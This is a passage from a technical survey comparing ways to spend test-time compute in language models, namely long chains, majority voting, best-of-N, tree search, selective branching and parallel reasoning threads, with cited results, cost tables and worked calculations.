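That task requires a complete search, whereas a puzzle or a proof usually needs only one solution. The models also had to write their reasoning in a format that a program could check, which may have made the task harder. An agent with a code tool could list the orderings in a few lines. The study supports the narrower conclusion that these models couldn't reliably cover every possibility in text alone.

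### Revising an answer over many rounds

Another way to continue a search is to show the model its finished answer and have it try again. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of revision across separate replies in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*. They count one uninterrupted chain of thought as a single attempt, so their results don't directly measure backtracking inside it.

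They tested three methods:

- In **reasoning cache**, the model summarizes its previous answer and writes a new one from the summary.
- In **self-refine**, it criticizes its previous answer and revises it.
- In **recursive self-aggregation**, it keeps 12 answers per round and writes each new one after reading three from the round before.

Three models used each of the three methods on three sets of problems, for 27 combinations. The models were GPT OSS 120B and two weaker ones, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. The problems were 400 olympiad questions, 39 harder mathematics questions and 100 questions about games.

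Many runs soon stopped producing new ideas. Rance and colleagues call a set of similar answers an attractor if runs tend to end up in it and then have less than a 10% chance of leaving in the next round. The set must also contain no smaller set that qualifies. To find attractors, they grouped answers by the meaning of short summaries and counted how often runs moved between groups. As a check, they repeated single rounds from inside the attractors, and at least 92% of the new answers stayed there in every combination.

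On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. An attractor does no harm if its answers are correct, but two runs on the same question sometimes ended in different attractors, only one of which contained a correct answer. From such pairs, Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping the bad attractors could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points.

As a remedy, they picked one of the three models at random for each reply, since one model may not get stuck on the same ideas as another. The table shows the share of runs that entered an attractor within four rounds, averaged over the three problem sets.

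| Method | GPT OSS 120B alone | Random mix of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cache | 37.6% | 18.0% |
| Self-refine | 40.6% | 21.1% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 80.8% | 56.2% |
| Average | 53.0% | 31.8% |

The average fell by 21.2 points. In one case, GPT OSS kept answering 17,424 to an olympiad question because it had mistakenly included some even numbers. Gemma's answer, 132, was worse but came from a different approach. When GPT OSS had to reconcile the two, it identified the inconsistency and changed its answer to 263, which was also wrong. One round later, it reached the correct answer, 69,169.

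Runs that mixed the three models produced a correct answer at some point for 3.3 percentage points more problems than the same number of independent answers from the same models. The fairest comparison may be with GPT OSS, the strongest of the three, answering independently every time. The mix's average advantage over that baseline is about 1.9 points, although using GPT OSS alone also cost more.

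Finding a correct answer at some point is easier than ending with one. The mix of models also dropped correct answers it had found. In a longer test of recursive self-aggregation, GPT OSS alone had the highest final accuracy. Rance and colleagues then used the weaker models occasionally at first and phased them out by the last round. Final accuracy was then higher than with GPT OSS alone, by 2.2 points on the olympiad questions and 2.3 on the games, at a slightly lower cost.

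Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models, and their remedy of mixing models failed on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the model has to infer a pattern from examples. Runs with a single model entered attractors early only 8% to 26% of the time. GPT OSS alone found a correct answer for 60% to 65% of the puzzles, depending on the method, while the mix found one for about 55%. Rance and colleagues suspect that because a mathematics problem states a goal, a model can wrongly conclude that its answer meets it. The ARC puzzles state no such goal, so the model has less reason to stop looking.

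## Longer chains, repeated chains and trees at equal budgets

When branching search beats a single chain, it has usually also used far more computation. It is fairer to compare it with a longer chain, or with many separate chains, using the same amount of computation. In the 2023 Game of 24 test, tree search's lead fell from 70 percentage points to 25 when GPT-4 could write 100 chains and a program picked out any correct one.

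### Tokens, money and time

An equal budget can mean equal tokens, equal prices or equal waiting times. Suppose three methods tackle a 500-token question with Claude Fable 5.1, at the same prices and speed as in the earlier single-chain example:

- A single chain runs to 8,000 tokens.
- Eight chains of 1,200 tokens run at the same time.
- A tree search makes 40 calls in eight rounds of five. Each call reads 2,000 tokens and writes 150.

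| Method | Output tokens | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain | 8,000 | 40.5 cents | 118 s |
| Eight short chains | 9,600 | 52 cents | 20 s |
| Tree search | 6,000 | $1.10 | 36 s |

The tree generates the fewest tokens, the long chain costs the least and the short chains finish first. If caching cut the price of all the tree's input to a tenth of the normal rate, the tree would cost 38 cents and become the cheapest.

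*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports two token counts. Total tokens include everything the model writes. Sequential tokens, which set a minimum waiting time, include only those that must follow one another, so for parallel chains the count is the length of the longest chain. Hariri and colleagues also count evaluator calls separately, because some selection rules compare every pair of answers, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers.

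### Having a correct chain and finding it

For N chains, self-consistency selects

â = the answer a that maximizes (1/N) ∑ 1[aᵢ = a]

Here aᵢ is the answer of chain i, and 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if that answer equals a and 0 if it doesn't. Chains without a readable answer don't count. Best-of-N instead has an evaluator give each chain a score jᵢ and returns the chain with the highest:

i* = the chain i that maximizes jᵢ

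Unlike a vote, this also works for programs and essays.

Both methods need at least one correct chain. If each chain is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k chains include a correct one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.3 and k = 8, this is 94%. The formula applies to a single problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) that using a benchmark's average p overestimates the result. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 60% of the time and the other half never. Its average p is 0.3, but eight chains will include a correct one for just under 50% of the problems, rather than 94%.

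Picking the correct chain is a separate problem. In the next table, all the wrong chains make the same mistake.

| Chains | At least one correct, p = 40% | Majority correct, p = 40% | Majority correct, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 25% | 75% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 98% |

A majority vote selects the most common answer, even if it is wrong. If each chain has a 40% chance of being correct and the wrong chains all give the same answer, generating more chains makes it almost certain that at least one is correct, but also that the vote selects the wrong answer. Voting works better when the wrong answers vary. If 30% of the chains are correct and the rest are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 10% of the votes, so a large vote will nearly always be right.

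Best-of-N can rescue a rare correct answer, but it depends on the evaluator. Hariri and colleagues warn that accuracy can rise and then fall as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the evaluator overrates. Suppose 30% of chains are correct, 68% contain ordinary mistakes, and 2% contain a mistake so persuasive that the evaluator scores it above any correct answer. Best-of-N then succeeds with probability

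0.98ᴺ − 0.68ᴺ

The chance of selecting a correct answer is 30% with one chain, 80% with eight, 52% with 32 and 13% with 100. A language model used as the evaluator may also favor longer answers or those in a certain position in the list.

### Problems that short chains can't share

Some problems need one long line of reasoning. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study one such problem. The model gets a shuffled list of links in a network, a starting point and two targets, and has to say which target the starting point leads to. Exactly one target is correct, so guessing is right half the time.

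Their theorem covers models with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. For a network of n points, one chain whose length grows as a power of n can solve the problem. But a majority vote over chains of fixed length stays close to 50% accuracy for large networks, even if the number of chains grows as any power of n. A short chain amounts to a shallow circuit, one with a fixed number of layers of simple operations. Counting votes adds only a few more layers, so the vote is still a shallow circuit. The theorem assumes that such circuits can't solve every problem that a computer can solve with only a logarithmic amount of memory.

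This compares two extremes and doesn't yet show an exponential gap. The exponential gap comes from a simplified model in which the reasoner can only look up the neighbors of a point it has already reached. The network has d stages in a row, each with a route of l links and another of 2l. With slightly more than 2ld queries, a single search almost always succeeds when d is large. With slightly fewer than 1.5ld, its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with d, so a majority vote needs exponentially many such searches to be right even two-thirds of the time. These searches fail even though they have more queries than the shortest route has links, which is ld. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that real chains of thought face the same restriction.

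The idea was tested by training small four-layer models on similar networks that also had dead ends. Some models learned from shortest paths, some from paths that could include detours, and some from complete searches. On networks with five stages, the models trained on searches always found a valid path. Those trained on paths with possible detours found one 11% of the time, and those trained on shortest paths never did in the test. The shortest-path models did no better at each junction than choosing at random. Random choices would produce a valid path once in 3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹ attempts for d stages, or once in 768 for five. At that rate, it takes about 530 chains to have an even chance of at least one valid path.

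The successful chain was long because it contained a search, including the wrong turns. Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to produce such chains. Four rounds of training a detour model on its own correct outputs raised its success rate on three-stage networks from 21% to 92% and made its chains longer.

Larger reasoning models followed the same pattern. Qwen3-32B and two others needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and voting helped little below that length. Once the chains were long enough, extending them brought diminishing returns, and adding chains became the better use of tokens. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports a similar benefit of length in a game tournament. GPT-OSS-120B searched more possibilities in its chain at high effort than at medium effort, and won more often.

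### Latent thought and parallel steps

One disadvantage of a long chain is that it has to write independent steps one after another. In latent thought, a model feeds its internal numbers back through the network for another round of computation instead of turning them into a token. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent a task as a graph whose size is the number of operations and whose depth is the length of the longest path. They prove that a chain can do the task in a number of steps proportional to the size, while latent thought needs only a number of rounds proportional to the depth.

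Adding 16 numbers takes 15 additions. A chain that writes one addition per step needs 15 steps. Latent thought could do eight additions at once, then four, two and one, and finish in four rounds. If every addition needed the previous result, latent thought would also need 15 rounds and would lose this advantage.

Xu and Sato also prove, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, that latent thought can solve problems that a chain can't when both get the same small number of steps (a power of log n, where n is the input length). The comparison counts steps rather than arithmetic operations. One form of latent thought reprocesses the whole text in every round, but Xu and Sato argue that a round takes about as long as writing a token, because decoding leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle.

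The proofs allow a different model for each input length, and the models have to be wide enough to hold many results at once. The proofs also don't show whether training would find these solutions. Written chains have the advantage in tasks that need randomness. A chain can use sampling to estimate how many solutions a problem has, even in some cases where latent thought without randomness can't compute the number.

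### Revising one answer or voting on several

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared two ways to use the same number of output tokens. In the parallel version, a model wrote three, six or nine independent chains, and a majority vote decided the answer. In the sequential version, the model wrote one chain and then repeatedly reviewed and continued its earlier reasoning, until there were as many steps as there were chains in the parallel version. A vote across the answers from all the steps decided the final answer, and it could give more weight to answers with higher model confidence.

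Five open models answered questions from GPQA Diamond and from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year. Of the 45 resulting settings, the sequential version scored higher in 43, tied in one and scored lower in one. The most extreme case was Qwen3-235B with six chains or steps on AIME 2025, where the sequential version scored 76.7% and the parallel version 30.0%.

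The token limit probably accounts for part of the gap. Each chain or step was limited to 4,096 tokens. A sequential run that reached the limit could continue in the next step, so one line of reasoning could use up to 24,576 tokens. A parallel chain that reached the limit had to stop, and it was left out of the vote if it had no answer yet. The test therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning as well as revision with voting.

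Results from Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Sharma and Chopra's parallel scores were unusually low. With voting over eight chains, Qwen3-235B scored 83.3% on AIME 2024 in Agarwal and colleagues' test, but 40.0% in Sharma and Chopra's with either six or nine chains. Agarwal and colleagues list a limit of 5,000 tokens per chain, but their longest chains averaged 5,700, so the actual limit must have been higher.

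Their 83.3% equals the sequential version's score with six steps, so a better parallel test could close the whole gap on the 2024 problems. Their vote scored 46.7% on the 2025 problems, which would close about a third of the gap there. This comparison is rough because the prompts and settings differed.

Sharma and Chopra's figures also conflict in places. Their main results list GPT-OSS-120B at 66.7% on AIME 2024 with six sequential steps. Their comparison of voting rules lists at most 56.7% for the same setting, which equals the parallel score. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

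A separate test gives stronger evidence for revision. Qwen3-30B answered GPQA Diamond questions with total budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and the researchers forced both versions to use the full budget. The sequential version scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher at every budget.

Even then, the budgets were equal only in output tokens. Six steps in a row take about six times as long as six parallel chains, and the model has to reread the earlier steps at each new one. Revision can also stall. Rance and colleagues found that models kept returning to similar answers.

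### Longer isn't always better, and neither is wider

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight open models on AIME and GPQA Diamond, generating more than 30 billion tokens. No method was best in every case, partly because chain length had different effects on different models. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate in its shorter chains, even on hard problems, with 61% correct compared with 48% for its longer ones. Qwen3-32B was also more accurate in its shorter chains on easy problems, but on hard ones its longer chains were right 45% of the time and its shorter ones 22%. These figures compare chains that the models happened to write, so they don't show how making a chain longer would affect its accuracy.

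Beam search did poorly. The table compares a beam of eight routes with a majority vote over eight chains. Token counts are averages over all question sets.

| Model | Total tokens, beam | Total tokens, vote | AIME 2024, beam | AIME 2024, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 107,000 | 106,000 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98,900 | 89,600 | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34,800 | 32,000 | 73.3% | 80.0% |
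| Qwen3-235B | 33,100 | 35,800 | 33.3% | 83.3% |

On GPQA Diamond the methods were much closer. Making the beam wider lowered accuracy for some models and never clearly helped.

This is weak evidence against trees of thoughts because the beam kept the texts to which the model assigned the highest probability, without checking whether their reasoning was sound. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) similarly calls token-level beam search a weak baseline for chain of thought because it doesn't search at the level of solutions.

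Agarwal and colleagues also tried starting eight chains and taking the answer from the first to finish. With this method, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.7% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 83.3% from a vote, but Qwen3-32B fell from 90.0% to 40.0%. The reported savings in total tokens look too large. For QwQ-32B, the first chain finished after 9,600 tokens on average, yet the reported total is only 10,400, which seems to leave out most of what the other seven chains had written by then.

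### Tree search with the same evaluator

A test can isolate the effect of branching by giving tree search and best-of-N the same model, the same evaluator and similar numbers of tokens. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, to write step-by-step solutions, and trained a version of it to score them. They then compared 32 complete chains with two forms of Monte Carlo tree search.

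| Method | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Game of 24 tokens | Game of 24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 chains | 3,500 | 53.4% | 2,500 | 54.1% |
| Standard tree, small budget | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% |
| Standard tree, medium budget | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% |
| Standard tree, large budget | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% |
| Modified tree, large budget | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% |

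On the Game of 24, the small tree beat the chains by 20 points with fewer tokens, so branching itself must have helped. On GSM8K, the small tree led by under 3 points, and using several times as many tokens added almost nothing.

The standard tree got worse at the largest budget because it used too many of its trials on a few steps. The modified version uses sequential halving to spread trials more evenly. With eight candidate steps and 24 trials, it tries each candidate once and drops the worse half, tries the remaining four twice each and again drops the worse half, then tries the last two four times each.

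Tree search can also fail when the budget is small. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) gave two tree-search methods between 3,000 and 10,000 output tokens per problem. With 3,000 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a Monte Carlo method produced no answer for 74% of 500 mathematics problems because it had spread its tokens over too many unfinished routes. With 10,000 tokens, it still had no answer for 31%.

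The other method merges steps that look similar, and it answered 67% of the problems on the smallest budget. But it ran out of routes to extend, so it used only about 2,000 tokens however many it was allowed. With a smaller model on GSM8K, it ran out of routes on 1,308 of the 1,319 problems.

Elapsed time depends on how busy the server is. Beam search can extend all its routes at once, while ordinary Monte Carlo search needs the result of one trial before choosing the next. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, found that beam search was slower when many requests arrived together, because it generated more tokens and requests had to queue. The time within which 99% of requests finished was on average 1.64 times as long with beam search as with Monte Carlo search.

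Monte Carlo search was also slightly more accurate, scoring 75.3% compared with the other method's 72.9% when both used Llama 3.1 8B on the same 500 mathematics problems. Both methods used a trained scorer for each step. The study didn't compare them with a single chain, so it shows which search was more efficient but not whether searching was worthwhile.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

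Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, varied the evaluator's accuracy directly. CodeLlama-13B, a programming model, wrote database queries and short programs to solve GSM8K problems. The researchers compared best-of-five with repeated correction and a Monte Carlo tree search. In a simulation, they based the evaluator's score on the true result, then reversed it in a chosen share of cases.

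When the evaluator was at most 80% accurate, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. Its results improved sharply at 90%, which Chen and colleagues give as the minimum for a worthwhile gain. One reason is that tree search relies on the evaluator repeatedly, while best-of-N uses it only once, to choose among finished answers. If a search kept only one route and had to make four correct choices in a row, an evaluator with 80% accuracy would get all four right in 41% of cases, compared with 66% for one with 90% accuracy.

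Chen and colleagues then used real language models as evaluators. The table shows results on Bird, a set of difficult database questions. Without search, the model answered 16.0% of them correctly. Evaluator accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator scored the correct query higher than the wrong one.

| Evaluator | Its accuracy | Best of five | Tree search | Seconds, best of five | Seconds, tree search |
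|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 24 | 405 |
| GPT-3.5 that sees query results | 89.2% | 22.3% | 22.7% | 18 | 263 |
| Perfect, simulated | 100% | 27.0% | 29.3% | Not given | Not given |

Running each query and showing the evaluator the result helped far more than searching did. A query that doesn't run can't be right, yet half of the misjudged pairs the researchers examined for one evaluator involved such a query. With the better evaluator, tree search only matched best-of-five and took about 15 times as long. Overall, Chen and colleagues reported a slowdown of 10 to 20 times or more, mostly from completing each unfinished program several times so that the evaluator could score it.

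At least half of tree search's failures on questions that best-of-five got right happened because the evaluator gave a wrong program a high score, after which the search rarely explored alternatives. In the other cases, the search stopped before finding a correct program.

Later work has reduced the time searches take more than their need for accuracy. Scorers trained to judge unfinished solutions, like the one Ugadiarov and colleagues used, can assess branches before they are complete. Kim, Lee and colleagues also stopped searches early if an answer was good enough or no branch looked promising, and used the freed capacity for other searches. This cut the longest delays by a factor of up to 2.83 compared with ordinary Monte Carlo search, with similar accuracy.

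The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still lists evaluator accuracy of at least 90% as a requirement for Monte Carlo tree search. The figure is best taken as a warning, since the accuracy needed must vary with the task and the number of choices. Chen and colleagues tested one small generator from 2023 and found that tree search had no statistically significant advantage on GSM8K, even with a perfect evaluator.

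### Which tasks favor which method

A longer chain suits problems in which each step needs the previous result, such as tracing a path or carrying out a long calculation, but it takes longer to produce an answer. Voting among several chains isn't worthwhile if they are too short to finish such a problem.

Voting works well when a problem has a short answer and one chain can finish it, as long as the correct answer is more common than any particular mistake. Agarwal and colleagues recommend voting over many chains for every type of model they tested if the budget allows it. On a small budget, they recommend running a single chain for models that benefit from long reasoning, and running several chains and keeping the first to finish for the others. If a program can check the answers, as with equations, best-of-N is better than a vote because it needs only one correct chain.

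Trees help when a bad early step rules out success and the evaluator can detect this before the solution is complete. The Game of 24 meets both conditions, while GSM8K rarely meets the first. *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs* (2024) compared chains and trees on six tasks, from school mathematics to planning air travel and stacking blocks. Trees similarly did better than chains on the tasks that were hard to compute, and both methods benefited from splitting the task into easily learned steps.

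In open-ended writing, the choice between independent attempts and successive revisions depends on what the user wants. When Sharma and Chopra had GPT-OSS-120B write jokes, independent attempts covered a wider range of subjects, while successive revisions had a more varied vocabulary.

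## Branching only at the steps that need it

Tree search usually branches at every step, even where only one continuation makes sense. Suppose a solution has found that James writes 12 pages of letters a week, and the question asks for the total in a year. The next step is to multiply by 52. A search that samples and scores three versions of this step spends several times the compute on one multiplication. Some newer methods try to branch only where branching could change the answer.

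### A tree that continues as a chain when it can

Li (2026), in *Chain-in-Tree*, adds a check to existing tree searches such as Tree of Thoughts. It works as follows:

1. The model samples one or more candidates for the next step.
2. The check estimates whether alternatives to this step matter.
3. If they don't, the program adds one candidate to the text and returns to the first step, as in a chain.
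4. If they do, the program samples more candidates until it has a full set, scores them all and continues as a tree.

In direct judging, one of two kinds of check, the model samples one candidate step, and a judge (the same model or another one) rates how necessary it is. A rating of 4 means the step has to come next, and 1 means it is optional.

The agreement check samples as many candidates as a full branching would and groups those that mean the same thing. Its score is

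r = size of the largest group / number of candidates sampled

If r is at least 0.5, the search continues as a chain. With three candidates, r can be 1, 2/3 or 1/3, so two matching candidates are enough. This applies the idea behind self-consistency to a single step instead of a final answer.

The saving in calls is easy to work out. Let k be the number of candidates per state, B the number of states the search keeps and D the number of steps. A full tree then needs

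∑ k · min(B, kᵗ), for t from 0 to D − 1

calls to generate steps, where min(B, kᵗ) is the number of states it extends at depth t. The table uses k = 3, B = 3 and D = 4, and assumes that the check chains the first two steps.

| Step | Full tree | Direct judging | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
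| **Total** | **30** | **14** | **18** |

Direct judging adds at least three calls here, one for each chained step and one for the step where the tree starts to branch. But the search doesn't have to score the chained steps, so it scores 12 candidates instead of 30.

### Results on mathematics problems

Li tested the method in 14 settings, with three kinds of tree search, two sets of mathematics problems, and either Qwen3-32B or the smaller, older Llama 3 8B. The table shows Tree of Thoughts with Qwen3-32B on 100 problems from each set. MATH-500 contains competition problems, and Li used only those whose answer is a single number.

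| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K hours | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 96% | 1.0 | 79% | 1.6 |
| Full tree | 98% | 2.3 | 87% | 21.0 |
| Tree with direct judging | 97% | 0.5 | 86% | 4.6 |
| Tree with agreement, comparing pairs | 96% | 1.3 | 84% | 6.0 |

In Li's summary, direct judging cuts running time by 75–85%, often with little or no loss of accuracy. The Qwen3-32B results fit that summary, with savings of 77–82%, but savings with the Llama models ranged from 40% to 81%, and accuracy sometimes fell. On MATH-500, Llama solved 39% of problems with the full tree, 34% with a single chain, and only 27% when it judged its own steps. Using Qwen as the judge raised accuracy to 36%, but the search branched more often, and the saving fell from 69% to 40%.

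The agreement check was less stable. One version has a model sort all the candidates into groups in a single call, and it needed more step-generating calls than the full tree in 4 of the 14 settings. The version that compares candidates in pairs needed more in one setting. Li's proof that chaining can't increase these calls applies to searches of equal depth, but real searches can run deeper. The excess came from a few problems with unusually deep or wide searches, and problem difficulty did not predict it.

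GSM8K is too easy to test the most important part of the method, which is detecting when a step needs alternatives. A single chain already solved 96 of the 100 problems, so a check that never allowed branching would have looked nearly perfect. Such problems can show only that the check saves work where alternatives don't matter. Differences in output length also complicate the speed comparison. Direct judging was faster than the single chain on GSM8K because it wrote about a third as many tokens, evidently in terser steps.

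MATH-500 is a better test because the full tree scored eight points higher than the single chain there. Direct judging kept seven of those points. On all 316 problems with numerical answers, direct judging cut the running time from 42.4 hours to 8.7, while accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87%.

### When the model agrees on the wrong step

Li also tested the methods on BlocksWorld, a planning task in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks one move at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted ten tasks with each method. The full-tree method used a form of Monte Carlo tree search.

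| Method | Tasks solved | Cost of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain (ReAct) | 2 | $0.55 |
| Full tree | 5 | $8.86 |
| Tree with direct judging | 4 | $6.97 |
| Tree with agreement | 2 | $1.67 |

With the agreement check, the search almost turned into a single chain and solved no more tasks than a single chain did, even though Li had raised the temperature to 1 and required practically complete agreement before chaining. Direct judging lost one task and saved only 21% of the cost. Ten tasks are far too few to rank the methods, but the costs show that the agreement check rarely allowed a branch.

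The weakness is that agreement measures which step the model proposes most often, and that step isn't always right. In the earlier two-route example, the model chose the hopeless route A 90% of the time. If it samples three candidates, at least two will take route A in 97% of cases, so an agreement check that follows the majority would commit to A even more often than a single sample does. Requiring all three to agree still leads to A 73% of the time. A judge could in principle point out route B, but only if it uses information that the model didn't use when it proposed the step.

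*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) applies selective branching to reasoning models. The model first writes one chain by greedy decoding. The program then picks a point in that chain, samples many continuations from there and takes a majority vote. In tests with three reasoning models, this method achieved accuracy comparable to voting over complete chains, while using 7–30% fewer tokens and 38–57% less running time. Later forking points often worked much better than early ones, but a late fork can't help if the earlier steps have already ruled out the correct answer.

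A program can also speed up a tree search without pruning it. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, ran the independent calls of a Tree of Thoughts search in parallel, which cut the average time for a Game of 24 puzzle from 782 seconds to 31. Reusing the results of identical calls within a puzzle reduced the cost from 29.6 to 25.1 cents. On such a system, branching less would save less time but still save tokens.

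### Choosing a method for each question

Instead of deciding at every step, a system can decide once, before the model starts to answer. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, give each method s a utility for each question x:

U(s, x) = a(s, x) − λ_T · T(s, x) − λ_L · L(s, x)

Here a is the probability of a correct answer, T the number of output tokens and L the time taken. The weights λ_T and λ_L are how much accuracy the user would give up to save a token or a second. The system picks the method with the highest utility.

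Suppose a vote over several chains takes 3,000 tokens and 5 seconds, while a beam search takes 8,000 tokens and 40 seconds. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens and 0.003 per second, the total penalty is 0.045 for the vote and 0.20 for the beam search. Beam search is then worth choosing only if it is at least 15.5 percentage points more likely to be right. The system therefore votes on an easy question where the vote has a 90% chance of being right and beam search has 94%, but uses beam search on a hard question where the chances are 20% and 45%.

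None of these quantities is known in advance, so the system has to predict them. Huang and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate accuracy from the question and the method's settings. For tokens and time, they used each method's average on the training questions, which worked almost as well as the true values.

They tested the system with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, where it chose among majority voting, best-of-N and beam search at various sizes. With no penalty on token use, it reached nearly 50% accuracy at about 40 seconds per question, while the fixed methods leveled off lower. As the penalties rose, it used beam search less and generated fewer candidates. The results are curves of accuracy against resource use, so they don't give a single percentage saved. The beam search also relied on a 7-billion-parameter scorer, much larger than the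 model it scored, so the balance between methods could be quite different for a strong reasoning model.

A decision made beforehand can't account for problems that appear partway through. DART partly avoids this by having the model draft short answers first and reason at length only if they disagree.

### Models that split and merge their own reasoning

In the methods so far, an outside program decides when to branch. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to make this decision itself. At any point in its text, the model can write a "spawn" command that starts several child threads, each with its own short context. The children work in parallel without seeing each other's text. Each ends with a "join" command containing the text it selects to pass on, and the parent continues from its own text plus these messages.

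In the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the parent could give one child the numbers 4, 4 and 10 and another the numbers 10, 13 and 13. The first child would return 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. The second would return no solution, and its failed attempts would never enter the parent's context. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), a later system of the same type, contrasts this with majority voting, which combines chains only after they are complete.

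Pan and colleagues trained a 228-million-parameter model on Countdown puzzles, first on searches written by a program and then by reinforcement learning. They compared it with a model that wrote its whole search as one chain:

| Limit | One chain at a time | Parallel threads |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens per context | 60.0% | 83.4% |
| 20,000 tokens in total | 66.6% (vote over 7 chains) | 80.1% |
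| About 5 seconds per puzzle | 57.3% | 75.2% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison. In the top row, every child had its own context, so the parallel model could write far more in total. In the bottom row, it could use seven extra GPUs for the children. With fewer than about 4,000 tokens in total, the parallel model did worse because it used some of them to instruct its children. With more, it matched the share of puzzles that at least one of eight serial searches solved, using 57.4% less computation.

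Reinforcement learning raised the parallel model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4% and its average number of children from 6.1 to 8.2. The accuracy gain came from searching more rather than searching better. When the researchers made the model use ten children, it scored 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after it.

*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and to competition mathematics. It distinguishes subtasks, which all contribute to the answer, from trials, which test competing ideas. The paper analyzed nine models' reasoning on 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using summaries for commercial models, which hide their full reasoning. Trials made up 51% to 76% of the steps that could run in parallel, so a system that only splits problems into parts would miss most of these opportunities.

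On AIME 2024, running the branches in parallel cut the time from 304 to 188 seconds on the easiest problems and from 716 to 487 seconds on the hardest, a speedup of 1.4 to 1.6 times. The whole text had about 1.7 times as many tokens as the longest path. That ratio compares a parallel run with the same text written in sequence, but an ordinary chain might have skipped some of the branches. The user still pays for the tokens in every branch.

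### Parallel chains that share their findings

Separate chains often repeat each other's work. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Share More, Search Less*, illustrate the loss with a simplified model in which K branches give equally noisy evidence and the noise of any two has correlation ρ. Together they are worth only

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent branches. For 64 branches and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 9, and no number of branches can be worth more than 10.

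Collaborative parallel thinking pauses all branches after every 2,048 tokens. The model extracts useful findings from each one, such as an intermediate result or a counterexample, and a program removes near-duplicates. Every branch then gets up to 512 findings in its context. Sharing starts only when new findings arrive at less than 40% of their initial rate, and stops when the rate falls below 10%. With 64 branches of a small Qwen model on a set of competition problems, an average branch was right 58.4% of the time with this delay and 53.1% when sharing began immediately. Immediate sharing presumably made the branches too similar too soon.

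Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy for the same waiting time than three other parallel methods, again as curves without an overall figure. In a test that isolated the effect of sharing more, raising the limit from 32 findings to 512 reduced the tokens per problem from 1.53 million to 1.42 million, or 7%. In another test, they report 1.47 million rather than 1.42 million for the same settings, which would make the saving only 4%.

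Extracting and filtering the findings took 15–19% of the running time. The server must also reprocess each branch's context whenever the shared findings change, so the method can require more computation even when it generates fewer tokens.

### Parallel thinking as a commercial product

Google sells a mode called Deep Think for difficult problems. According to Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, it uses "advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously." In *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, Willison quotes an earlier description of the 2.5 version, in which the model can also revise and combine ideas over time, which sounds closer to merging branches than to a simple vote. 9to5Google reports in *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think rolling out now for Google AI Ultra* that Google also used reinforcement learning to encourage the model to use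 these longer reasoning paths.

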